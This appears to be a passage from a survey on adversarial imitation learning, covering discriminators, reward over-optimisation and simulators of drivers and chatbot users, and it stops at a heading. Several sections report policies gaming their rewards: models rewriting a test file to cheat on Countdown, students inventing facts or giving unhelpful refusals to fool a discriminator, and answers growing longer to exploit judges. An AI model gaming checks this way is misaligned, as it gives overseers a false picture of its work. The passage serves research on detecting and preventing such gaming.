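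A change to Q changes the policy and the reward together, so neither has to chase the other. In the main version, training maximises

E_H[r − r²/(4α)] − (1 − γ)E[V(s_0)],

where E_H averages over human behaviour. This raises the reward for what people did, keeps it from growing too large, and lowers the value of the starting state so that behaviour in general doesn't look equally good. If Q is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, the problem has a single peak. A neural network loses that guarantee.

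With one demonstration per task, Garg and colleagues report these scores:

| Task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

This approach is somewhat less flexible. The recovered reward depends on the environment's dynamics, so it doesn't transfer easily to a new environment, and the standard version needs the demonstrator's actions.

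IQ-Learn is also unstable. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) traces this to an arbitrary scale for Q, training targets that can explode, and the same mishandling of finished episodes. Penalising large rewards only on human data leaves the best reward unbounded. Applying the penalty equally to the policy's data also gives the bounded reward that Li and colleagues later used in SPIF.

In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) replace the discriminator with a direct comparison of the expert and the policy. They estimate each one's discounted totals for a set of learned features and use the differences as the reward's weights, so the policy gets more reward for features on which the expert scores higher. The method needs no recorded actions, and from a single demonstration it beat its competitors by 16%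 on average over ten control tasks. Its reward still changes as the policy changes, and it can only correct differences that affect the features' averages.

Chirra and colleagues describe the results of non-adversarial methods as mixed, and say that adversarial methods often do as well or better.

### Adversarial training for text

Text made every one of these problems worse. An image GAN improves its generator by passing gradients back through the discriminator, which works because a pixel can change slightly, whereas a word can only be replaced by another word. In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by treating the generator as a policy and the discriminator's score as its reward. Since their discriminator could score only complete sequences, they estimated the value of a partial one by completing it in several ways. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*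 (2017) applied the adversarial approach to conversation.

Many variants followed, and most of the papers introducing them reported better samples than cloning. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that the comparison was unfair because it ignored diversity. Lowering any language model's *temperature* makes likely words even likelier, so its text becomes safer but less varied. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, two words with probabilities of 80% and 20% shift to 94% and 6%. On a test that measured only how probable the samples were under the true source (lower is better), four GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74. A cloned model scored 9.40 at the normal temperature and 5.50 at 0.4.

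Caccia and colleagues then measured quality and diversity together over a range of temperatures. Cloned models did better than the GANs throughout, even though the researchers gave their own GAN 300 tuning trials and the cloned model only 50. They also found that most of the official GAN programs were prone to extreme mode collapse. Exposure bias, the problem these GANs were meant to solve, did less damage than adversarial training itself. A user simulator can't use a low temperature, because that would distort how often users take each action, but cloned models also did better when diversity was high.

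*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap considerably. Its model was slightly more consistent over a whole text than a model trained by cloning, but less consistent locally.

Wu and colleagues brought in pretrained models. Their generator was GPT-2 and their discriminator was built on RoBERTa, a model trained to represent text. Simply adding these to earlier methods didn't work. They also had the discriminator compare a real text with a generated one for the same prompt, limited the size of policy updates with PPO, and mixed human-written texts into the generator's training with a constant reward. Judges compared the results with a cloned GPT-2:

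| Task | Adversarial model preferred | Cloned model preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image captions, no prompt | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| News sentences, no prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Sentences from given concepts | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| Story endings | 60.5% | 23.4% |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. This is encouraging for user simulators, which always respond to a conversation. But the judges chose the text with better logic and common sense, and real users' messages often have little of either.

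### Starting closer to human text

Today's language models start much closer to human writing than the generators of 2016 did. A discriminator can't separate their output from human text as easily, and a random sample is more likely to contain something worth rewarding. Policy optimisation has also improved, and methods such as PPO and KL penalties keep each update small enough for the discriminator to adapt to.

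A good initial policy helps only if the first updates don't destroy it, as they did in the experiments of Orsini and colleagues. Two recent methods avoid this by training the discriminator alone at first. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which trains language models on human demonstrations and automatically checkable tasks, does so for 20 steps. *FAIL* (2026), a method for image generation, also freezes its generator at the start. Both build the discriminator from the pretrained generator, so the discriminator starts with a useful representation of the data.

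*FAIL* also mixes demonstrations into the policy's training, as Wu and colleagues did. Orsini and colleagues found that this barely helped in control tasks and sometimes hurt. The results may differ because good samples are harder to find by chance among all possible texts or images.

*Right in the Right Way* keeps old samples in the discriminator's training data so that the discriminator can still detect mistakes the policy might return to. It also shows the discriminator only those model answers that pass the automatic check, so the discriminator has to learn how correct model answers differ from human ones and can't rely on errors to tell them apart. No program can check whether a real user would have sent a particular message, but simple rules like those that filter UserLM's output could at least remove the most obvious signs that a message was generated.

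## How a policy exploits its discriminator

Even when adversarial training runs smoothly, a policy can get high scores from its discriminator without behaving more like a person. This happens in two ways. The discriminator may separate human from model behaviour by an irrelevant cue, such as the lighting in a video or the length of a message, so its rewards teach the policy the wrong thing. Or it may wrongly classify some odd behaviour as human, and the policy then finds that behaviour and repeats it.

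### Irrelevant cues

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied irrelevant cues with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images. For each task they recorded 100 demonstrations by people controlling the arm. A version of GAIL, which ended episodes early once the robot began to succeed, learned to lift a red block and scored about 165 out of 200. With two irrelevant blocks added to the table, the score fell to about 30. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration, and it classified any other layout as the robot's.

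Two checks support this explanation. The same method did much better when training episodes started from the layouts in the demonstrations. The researchers also collected 25 new human demonstrations, and the discriminator gave them a D below 0.5, although it gave the original ones a D close to 1.

The problem gets worse as the policy improves. At first, the discriminator can identify the robot by its clumsy movements. Once the robot moves well, the discriminator has to rely more on whatever differences remain.

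A cue that the policy cannot change shrinks the useful part of the reward. Suppose a user simulator writes two messages. One is twice as common among humans as in the simulator's output, and the other is half as common. GAIL's rewards for them are 1.10 and 0.41. Now suppose the discriminator also receives the date, and the dates on simulated conversations are 100 times rarer in the human data than in the simulated data. The rewards fall to 0.020 and 0.005, and the gap between them shrinks to less than a fortieth of its original size. AIRL's log-ratio would preserve the gap in principle, but a discriminator that can classify almost everything by date gains little accuracy from learning about the messages.

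If the policy can change a cue that the discriminator relies on, it learns to change it in whatever way raises its reward. In the story-writing experiments of *Right in the Right Way*, a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated widely during training. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that such cues can lead a policy to situations that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

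Ordinary regularisation doesn't reliably help, because the irrelevant cue is often simpler to learn than the relevant one. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalisation, which did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed when extra blocks were present. Their remedy uses images that contain almost no task behaviour, such as the first ten frames of each episode. If the discriminator can still distinguish the robot's frames from the demonstrators', it must be using an irrelevant cue, so training reverses its objective on those frames until it no longer can. With this change, the robot scored about 180 with the extra blocks present, better than the human demonstrators.

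A developer of user simulators could do something similar by passing copies of real messages through the simulator's formatting and training the discriminator not to distinguish them from the originals. The developer would still have to decide which features are irrelevant. Typing errors, for example, are part of the behaviour being simulated, even though they might look like noise.

### Why retraining closes off an exploit

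Suppose the discriminator mistakenly gives a D of 0.9 to any message that begins "Quick question". Each such message earns a reward of 2.30, and the simulator soon begins 60% of its messages this way, compared with 2% for real users. As the policy uses an exploit more often, the discriminator receives more examples of it labelled "model". After retraining, the best D for a message that begins "Quick question" is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 0.03, and the reward is also about 0.03.

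Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared fixed and retrained discriminators directly in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The researchers had access only to the text of their teacher, GPT-5-Chat, so its answers served as the demonstrations, in place of human ones. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a discriminator to score the teacher's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt, and uses the score as the student's reward.

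In one comparison, a discriminator was trained on a frozen student's answers for two passes through the data, then frozen while the student trained against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas the teacher averaged 329 on the main test set. The student did not collapse in this way over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept training alongside it.

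Ye and colleagues report no sign of reward hacking in the second case, but their figures for answer length suggest some drift. On the main test set, all five students trained with GAD wrote longer answers than the teacher, and longer than they had written before training. The researchers chose which saved version of each model to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length. The 14-billion-parameter student's answers went from 322 tokens to 439 with GAD, but were 319 tokens after cloning. GPT-4o, the judge, scored this student at 52.1 after GAD and 50.6 after cloning, and some of that difference may come from a bias towards longer answers. Retraining prevented a runaway exploit, but it didn't make the student match the teacher.

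### Why retraining is not a guarantee

A discriminator can only penalise differences that it can detect. In the table game Klask, for example, a discriminator given single frames couldn't detect bad play that unfolded over several frames. A larger discriminator doesn't always help. When Ye and colleagues paired a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, the student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8, which they attribute to an imbalance between the two models.

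Retraining can also make the discriminator forget. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a student that invents facts until the discriminator learns to penalise this, and then switches to unhelpful refusals. If the discriminator trains only on the latest answers, it then sees refusals but almost no invented facts. It can therefore stop penalising invented facts, and the student can go back to producing them.

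Their remedy is to keep a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons, roughly the last 16 steps' worth, and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still trains only on its new answers. Across two students and three AI judges, this raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD. In the one run they examined closely, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once, compared with six times under GAD.

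The pool biases the reward, because the discriminator's best score is the log-ratio between the teacher's distribution and that of *all* the student answers in the batch, old and new. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%. If the current student does the reverse, the best score favours A by log 16, or 2.77. If earlier students gave A half the time, mixing in an equal number of their answers reduces this to 2.01, so the discriminator reacts less to a temporary swing. But once the student matches the teacher, the old answers still leave a gap of 0.77 in favour of A, which pushes the student past the target until the pool reflects its newer answers. Ma and colleagues accept some of this bias in exchange for less noise.

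*Right in the Right Way*, which also reuses old answers, pauses training of the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the latest batch is 80% or more, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the policy.

Stored history does not cover behaviour that the policy has not tried yet. The discriminator's output for such behaviour is a guess based on other examples, and training can correct it only after the policy has tried the behaviour. In a simulated conversation, this delay wastes a few training steps, but for a system that acts in the real world, even one occurrence could be unacceptable. If the demonstrations contain the exploit, an accurate discriminator will penalise it only when the policy uses it more often than the demonstrators did.

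### Over-optimising a frozen reward model

RLHF normally freezes the reward model while the policy trains. Optimising the policy too far against a frozen reward model makes the true result worse, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

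The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed two simple formulas:

- Picking the proxy's favourite of n sampled answers: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers fitted this formula with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

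Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even after extra length stops helping. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimise more. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, so it worked only like stopping early, but they caution that this result may depend on their settings.

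Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about the rest. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 2M random draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, this form fitted the results closely. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it supports twice the KL divergence but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

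Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation.

Fresh comparisons should help for the same reason that retraining a discriminator does. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the gold score. They derived this result from their formula but did not test it. It can't hold for very large k, because the gain would grow without limit. The extra rounds also don't remove the part of the shortfall caused by ordinary noise in the reward model.

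Freezing a discriminator is riskier than freezing a reward model, because even a perfect discriminator is correct only for the policy it was trained against. GAIL discards its discriminator after training for this reason. A perfect reward model would stay correct as the policy changed, because the quality of an answer doesn't depend on which policy produced it.

### Multiplying a correctness check by the discriminator

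In *Right in the Right Way*, the discriminator is only part of the reward. Many language models train on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests. The check shows whether an answer works but not whether it is a sensible way to do the job, and the checking program may itself have flaws. The method, called VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), uses the reward

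r = check × D(φ(y)),

where y is the model's answer and the check is 1 if it passes and 0 if not. The feature map φ selects what the discriminator receives. For code, it removes the model's reasoning and leaves only the program. For stories, another model writes a short description of plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, which hides the length of the story.

The expected reward is the pass rate times the average D of the passing answers. For the best discriminator, that average is

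1/2 − 1/4 Σ (p − q)² / (p + q),

where p is the distribution of the demonstrations' features and q that of the passing answers'. It equals 0.5 for an exact match and 0 if the two have nothing in common. A policy that passes 60% of the time with a perfect match therefore earns 0.30 on average, and one that passes 95% of the time with an average D of 0.1 earns only 0.095. Using AIRL's log-ratio instead of D would cause trouble, because it is negative for unconvincing answers. A correct but unusual answer would then earn less than a wrong one.

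The researchers tested VARL on three tasks. In the first, the model repaired faulty programs, with 22,000 human repairs to learn from. In the second, it wrote stories from Reddit prompts, and during training an AI judge compared each story with a human one. In the third, Countdown, it had to write an arithmetic expression that combined three or four numbers to reach a target. It also had to return the file that tested its answer, so it could cheat by rewriting the test.

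| Task and measure | Before | VARL | Check alone | Discriminator alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program repairs that pass the tests | 50% | 65% | About as accurate as VARL, but rewrote whole programs | Small, human-like edits; no gain in accuracy |
| Stories that a second AI judge preferred to a human one | 2% | 22% | Slightly higher than VARL, but in a narrow range of styles | Small gain; stayed close to human style |
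| Countdown problems truly solved | 20% | 60% | Cheated almost every time | Little cheating, little gain |

When the check was the only reward, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. VARL's repairs were about as small as people's, but the last column shows that the discriminator did not teach the model to be correct. The researchers point out that a person's small edit is easy to copy, but the reason it is correct is much harder to see.

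On Countdown, VARL's cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell almost to zero, presumably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. By the end, VARL cheated 1% of the time, while models trained on the check alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty to keep them near a cloned model. The researchers argue that this penalty has little effect because it compares tokens, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one.

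Because the reward is the check multiplied by D, a cheating answer that the discriminator recognises earns almost nothing. If the two were added, that answer would still earn about 1, more than the 0.5 earned by an honest attempt that failed the check and had a D of 0.5. Adding did worse than multiplying on Countdown, but the choice made little difference for program repairs.

The Countdown demonstrations came from another model, o4-mini, and 10% of them contained cheating. A policy that matched them exactly would also have cheated sometimes, so the 1% cheating rate, though desirable in a problem-solver, is evidence that VARL did not match its demonstrations. One possible reason is that a policy rarely gets the reward for a behaviour it has almost stopped producing. The same tendency would be a fault in a user simulator, which needs to keep rare behaviour. The simulator's feature map would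 also have to be chosen carefully, because a summary that hides length would hide typing errors and curt replies too.

The researchers say that engineering effort reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it. They also do not expect VARL to prevent every kind of reward hacking. It works against cheating only when most of the demonstrations are honest.

### When a fixed discriminator is enough

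*AAPA* (Qian, An and colleagues, 2025) also combines a check with a discriminator, but keeps the discriminator fixed throughout training. The discriminator is an adapted reward model that estimates whether two texts came from the same source. For each prompt, it compares the policy's answer sentence by sentence with a stored answer from a large teacher model. The resulting score, between −1 and 1, enters training as a separate term with a very small weight, between 0.0001 and 0.01.

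On tests of following instructions, this method beat reinforcement learning on the check alone by 5.77 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 3.75 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Much of that gain came from cloning the teacher first, since the gains over cloning followed by the same reinforcement learning without the discriminator were 2.46 and 0.90 points. Keeping the discriminator's term small and separate also mattered. Performance fell from 76.25 to 68.47 when Qian and colleagues instead added the discriminator's raw score to the reward for passing the check. They warn that a weak teacher or a badly calibrated discriminator would make the signal less useful.

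Chen, Wang and colleagues (*SODA*, 2026) make a stronger case against retraining. They sampled the original student's answers once, briefly cloned the teacher, and then ran DPO with the teacher's answers as preferred and the stored student answers as rejected. The method matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, and trained ten times faster. They argue that it works because a small student's answers are nearly always worse than the teacher's. They note that the signal is most useful early and weakens as the student moves away from the stored answers.

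A fixed signal is enough when it has little influence or when training stops before the policy has changed much. It also helps if a reliable check provides most of the reward. None of these conditions held for the frozen discriminator of Ye and colleagues, whose score was the main reward over hundreds of steps.

Simulating users is harder for a fixed signal, because the aim is to get proportions right. Suppose a simulator originally writes detailed messages 50% of the time, real users do so 10% of the time, and cloning brings the simulator to exactly 10%. By the algebra behind DPO, the best policy under the method of Chen and colleagues is proportional to

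q₁ × (p/q₀)^(1/β),

where q₀ is the original simulator, q₁ the cloned one and p the real users. At β = 1, the share of detailed messages falls to about 1%, because the stored examples still show a simulator that writes too many. A discriminator retrained on the new simulator would give a detailed message a D of 0.89, and the reward would push the share back up.

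## Simulated drivers and embodied agents: three objectives compared

Many of the experiments described so far used demonstrations from trained agents or other models. Traffic recordings are a harder test of imitation because the demonstrators are people. They can also be used to train simulated drivers. Developers need these to test self-driving cars in simulation, because a recorded car cannot react when the car under test does something new.

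### One simulated driver in recorded traffic

*Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) applied GAIL to 45 minutes of publicly available traffic recordings from each of two Californian highways. The policy received 51 numbers describing its car, its lane and the distance to nearby vehicles, and chose an acceleration and a turn rate ten times a second. It drove one car for ten seconds while the other cars followed their recorded paths but could brake to avoid hitting it from behind. The researchers also trained the same networks by cloning for comparison.

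Cloning matched the recorded driver best for about the first two seconds, but then its errors accumulated. GAIL had the lowest collision and off-road rates of the learned models, and its cars changed lanes about as often as people do. Only GAIL and a set of hand-written driving rules kept the car on the road for long stretches.

Compounding errors in a cloned policy would produce this pattern, but part of GAIL's advantage may have another source. Kuefler and colleagues ended a run early if the car crashed, left the road or reversed, so GAIL's reward, which is biased towards longer runs, favoured avoiding those events regardless of what the discriminator had learned. The collision rates are also too high for every model. A car driven by the hand-written rules should never cause a crash, yet it crashed about as often as one driven by the best GAIL policy, probably because the recorded cars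 could not react fully to it.

The GAIL policy rarely braked hard, and on straight roads it kept switching between slight left and slight right turns. The researchers had removed the previous action from the inputs because policies relied on it too much, a misleading cue like the dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' example. Without it, a discriminator that evaluates one step at a time cannot directly detect that a left turn has just followed a right turn, which may explain some of the switching.

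### A hundred simulated drivers

A policy that drives well among recorded cars can fail when copies of it control the other cars too. Each copy makes small mistakes, which put its neighbours in traffic unlike anything in their training, so they make mistakes as well. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues found in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (2018) that ordinary GAIL got rapidly worse as it controlled more of the cars in a scene.

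Their remedy, PS-GAIL, trains one shared policy to drive many cars at once. Training added ten cars every 200 rounds and finished with 100 cars, each driving for 20 seconds. The shared policy stayed closer to the recordings than ordinary GAIL did, with fewer collisions and less off-road driving. Training required several of the stabilisers described earlier, including a gradient penalty and a store of recent behaviour for the discriminator. The researchers used a discriminator without memory of earlier steps because one with memory overfitted.

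PS-GAIL's cars still crashed and left the road too often. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) added penalties to the discriminator's reward and called the result RAIL. A car lost 2,000 points for a collision or for leaving the road, and 1,000 for braking harder than 3 m/s². A gentler version halved the maximum penalties, but the penalty for leaving the road began half a metre from the edge, and the penalty for braking began at 2 m/s².

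RAIL reduced all three events, as expected, since it penalised them. The cars also matched human drivers more closely in position, speed, lane changes and distance from the car in front, which is more informative because none of these was directly penalised. Keeping the cars out of situations that people avoid seems to have made the discriminator's comparisons more useful.

Penalties do harm when they target something people really do. The RAIL researchers' own analysis shows that a strict ban removes the behaviour from the policy even if the demonstrations contain it. This matters little for driving off the road, but real drivers sometimes brake hard, and a self-driving car has to cope when they do.

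A shared policy also tends to drive like an average driver. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe a test on a simulated oval track with four kinds of driver: aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating. GAIL kept to a driver's style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards the average. Another model, trained without a simulator, first summarised each driver's style from a short recording. It kept to the right speed but ran off the road.

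Burn-InfoGAIL combines the strengths of both. It infers a style from the seconds of recorded driving before the policy takes over, and it rewards the policy for driving in a way that reveals that style. It had the lowest errors over 30 seconds. The drivers in this test were programs with four fixed settings, so their styles were easier to separate than human styles would be.

### How Waymo scores realism

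The *Sim Agents* benchmark from Waymo, a self-driving car company, is now a standard test for traffic simulators. A simulator receives a map and one second of traffic, and has to produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds, controlling every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene. Waymo held no formal competition in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open.

Only one real future exists for each scene, so the benchmark measures how probable that future is according to the 32 simulated ones. It does this separately for features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and whether a car leaves the road. If 8 of the 32 simulated speeds fall in the same range as the recorded speed, the recorded speed has a probability of 0.25. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, give the score for one feature as

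(Π P)^(1/n),

where the product runs over the n combinations of road user and time step, and P is the simulated probability of the recorded value. The overall score is a weighted average over features.

This is close to the cloning objective, since it measures how probable the human behaviour is under the model. Unlike in cloning, the simulator has to act for eight seconds first, so its compounded errors count against it.

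But the score does not always favour matching human proportions. Suppose 60% of drivers turn left at a junction and the rest turn right. In a scene with one car, a simulator that always turns left scores 0.60 on average, and one that turns left 60% of the time scores 0.52. With two cars that choose independently, always turning left scores 0.36, because a single right turn brings the product to zero, while matching the proportions still scores 0.52. The benchmark therefore penalises missing behaviour more reliably in busy scenes.

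### What the leading traffic simulators optimise

The best entries start from cloning. SMART, the model behind several of them, divides movement into half-second tokens and learns to predict the next one, as a language model does. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) notes that models of this kind and models fine-tuned on their own simulated driving dominate the top of the leaderboard.

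CAT-K is the best-known form of that fine-tuning. The model drives through a recorded scene, and at each step it takes whichever of its K most probable moves stays closest to the recorded path. It then learns to predict the moves that bring it back towards the recording. This resembles DAgger, but uses the recording in place of an expert who answers questions.

Two recent methods use the benchmark score itself as a reward. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) introduces SMART-R1, which applies this kind of reinforcement learning between two rounds of CAT-K. Pei, Shi and Shen added the second CAT-K round because optimising the score can make the model lose some of what it learned from the recordings. Ahmadi and colleagues apply reinforcement learning directly to the cloned model.

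| Simulator | Training | Realism score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SMART, retrained by Ahmadi and colleagues | Cloning | 0.7824 |
| SMART with CAT-K | Cloning, then practice at returning to the recorded path | 0.7856 |
| SMART-R1 | Cloning, CAT-K, reinforcement learning on the score, CAT-K | 0.7858 |
| TrajTok | Next-token prediction | 0.7861 |
| RLFTSim | Cloning, then reinforcement learning on the score | 0.7867 |

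The top four scores are nearly equal, and the standard error of a score on a similar set of scenes was about 0.0003, so their order means little. Retraining SMART raised its score by 0.0069 over the published version, more than reinforcement learning then added.

None of these methods trains a discriminator, but in RLFTSim a reward with a fixed formula plays a similar role. It compares the score of a group of simulations with and without each member. Suppose the recorded car turned left, one of four simulated cars turns left and the other three turn right, and the score is the share that match the recording. The full group scores 0.25. Removing the left turn lowers the score to 0, and removing a right turn raises it to 0.33. Each simulation's reward is the average of the four leave-one-out scores minus the score with that simulation removed, so the left turn gets 0.25 and each right turn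 gets −0.08. As in GAIL, the reward for an action depends on how often the policy already takes it. Unlike a discriminator, the formula cannot start to rely on a new irrelevant cue, but it also cannot learn to detect a difference that its features miss.

Ahmadi and colleagues compared this reward with simpler ones:

| Reward added to the cloned model | Realism score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.7804 |
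| Penalties for collisions and leaving the road | 0.7786 |
| Closeness to the recorded path | 0.7801 |
| Both of these | 0.7803 |
| The realism score | 0.7830 |

The penalties that helped RAIL made this simulator slightly less realistic. The cloned model probably avoided crashes well enough that the penalties mainly pushed it away from human habits. The last row is less surprising, because the researchers trained the model on the same score they used to test it. They acknowledge that the score is only a stand-in for realism and that its flaws may have slowed recent progress.

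More realistic driving can also be less safe. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trained policies by self-play, in which copies of a policy learn by driving among one another. These policies scored 0.68 for realism, or 0.725 when the researchers used human data to keep them closer to human driving. SMART with closed-loop fine-tuning scored 0.755, but it crashed more and completed fewer journeys. In *Apollo World* (2026), fine-tuning with reinforcement learning cut collisions from 1.51% to 0.60% but increased the average distance from the recorded path from 0.74 to 0.78 metres. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often people would have crashed in the same scenes.

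Human comparisons have been used less. Ahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a person can take more than 40 seconds to rank a traffic simulation, far longer than people took to judge a short clip in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. One alternative is to generate the preferences automatically by comparing occupancy measures with the recordings.

The move away from discriminators has come under conditions where cloning should be enough. Kuefler and colleagues had 90 minutes of traffic data and used continuous actions. Today's models learn from about 487,000 recorded scenes, choose from a fixed set of movements and have to drive for only eight seconds. This is indirect evidence that cloning is enough, because none of these comparisons includes a version of SMART trained against a discriminator.

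### Following instructions in the Playhouse

DeepMind's Playhouse experiments come closest to trying all three objectives in one environment, a simulated house full of furniture and toys. One player gives an instruction or asks a question in ordinary language, and the other carries it out or answers.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) started by cloning the behaviour of pairs of people, recorded playing both roles. The agents then practised, and a GAIL-style discriminator rewarded them for behaving like the people in the recordings. The researchers also added auxiliary training tasks. People judged the agents by watching videos and by playing with them, and the discriminator's reward and the auxiliary tasks both improved on cloning alone.

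In 2021 the same group got good results without a discriminator. They trained an agent with only cloning and auxiliary tasks, and it succeeded in 75% of its interactions with people who were not trying to make it fail.

In 2022 the group turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They recorded people giving instructions to an agent trained by imitation, and asked annotators to mark the moments when it made progress or regressed. They then trained a reward model on these marks to predict which of two moments in an episode was better. Training the agent on that reward improved it on every measure they used, including people's judgements of live interactions.

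These results don't show that human feedback works better than a discriminator. The 2020 study compared cloning with and without a discriminator, the 2022 study compared an imitation agent before and after feedback, and the two used different agents, data and tests. Adding either one also let the agent act during training, which could explain some of the improvement in each study.

The two rewards had different aims as well. The discriminator rewarded behaviour that resembled a person's, and the annotators rewarded progress on the task.

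### When one player can exploit the others

When a simulation includes several people, each person's best behaviour depends on what the others do. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) extended GAIL to this case by giving each agent its own discriminator. PS-GAIL is the special case in which all the agents share one policy and one discriminator.

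Song and colleagues assume that the demonstrators are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Assuming also that the inferred rewards have a unique equilibrium, they prove a counterpart of Ho and Ermon's result, in which each agent's policy should match its expert's occupancy measure when all the other players are experts. The experts are not available during training, so the practical method has the learned agents play with one another and matches the occupancy measure of the whole group.

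That leaves a gap. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, ask how much a player could gain by deviating while all the others keep to their learned policies. They call the largest such gain the Nash gap, and it is zero in an equilibrium. Their main results for exact matching are:

- If the experts are in equilibrium and visit *every* state with some probability, a group of policies with exactly the same state-action occupancy measure has a Nash gap of zero.
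- If the experts leave some states unvisited, this can fail. Theorem 2, adapted from earlier work by Tang and colleagues, says that there is a game in which the learned policies match the experts' occupancy measure exactly, but the Nash gap grows in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).
- Matching only how often the group visits each state, without the actions, can fail just as badly even if the experts visit every state.

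Theorem 2 shows that a bad case exists, but not that every game is like this. It is consistent with the earlier result that equal occupancy measures give equal returns, because that result applies only while everyone follows the learned policies.

Suppose drivers never force their way into a lane, because the drivers already there wouldn't brake and the cars would crash. Waiting for a gap is worth 1 to the merging driver, and forcing in is worth −10. The recordings contain no forced merges, so they can't show how the other drivers would respond. A simulator in which everyone brakes for a car that forces its way in could therefore match the recordings perfectly. If forcing in is worth 2 in that simulator, a self-driving car trained there would learn to do it and then crash among real drivers. An assistant trained against simulated users could learn to exploit them in the same way.

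A discriminator doesn't solve this problem, because once the policies match the recordings, none of them visits the missing states. Cloning has the same blind spot, but Bergerault and colleagues give one condition under which it is safe. If each expert's policy is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do, the Nash gap is at most

2nε / (1−γ)²,

where n is the number of players and ε is the largest average difference between any player's action probabilities and their expert's, measured in the states the experts visit. With two players, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 4, out of a possible 20. At γ = 0.99 it is 400, twice the largest possible gap, so it guarantees nothing. Driving doesn't meet the condition in any case, since whether to pull out depends on whether the other driver will slow down.

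The researchers suggest adding demonstrations of people behaving suboptimally. In the merging example, that means recording some drivers who do push in, so that the simulator can learn how other drivers react.

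## Simulated users of chatbots: likelihood, judges and discriminators compared

Three studies from 2026 trained language models to write like people in conversation and reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. In January, a Stanford group found that raising the likelihood of real replies worked and that rewards from a judge model failed. In June, an MIT-led group found that a judge worked better than likelihood. In October, researchers at Cornell and Microsoft found that judges failed and a retrained discriminator worked.

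### Rewarding similarity to the real reply

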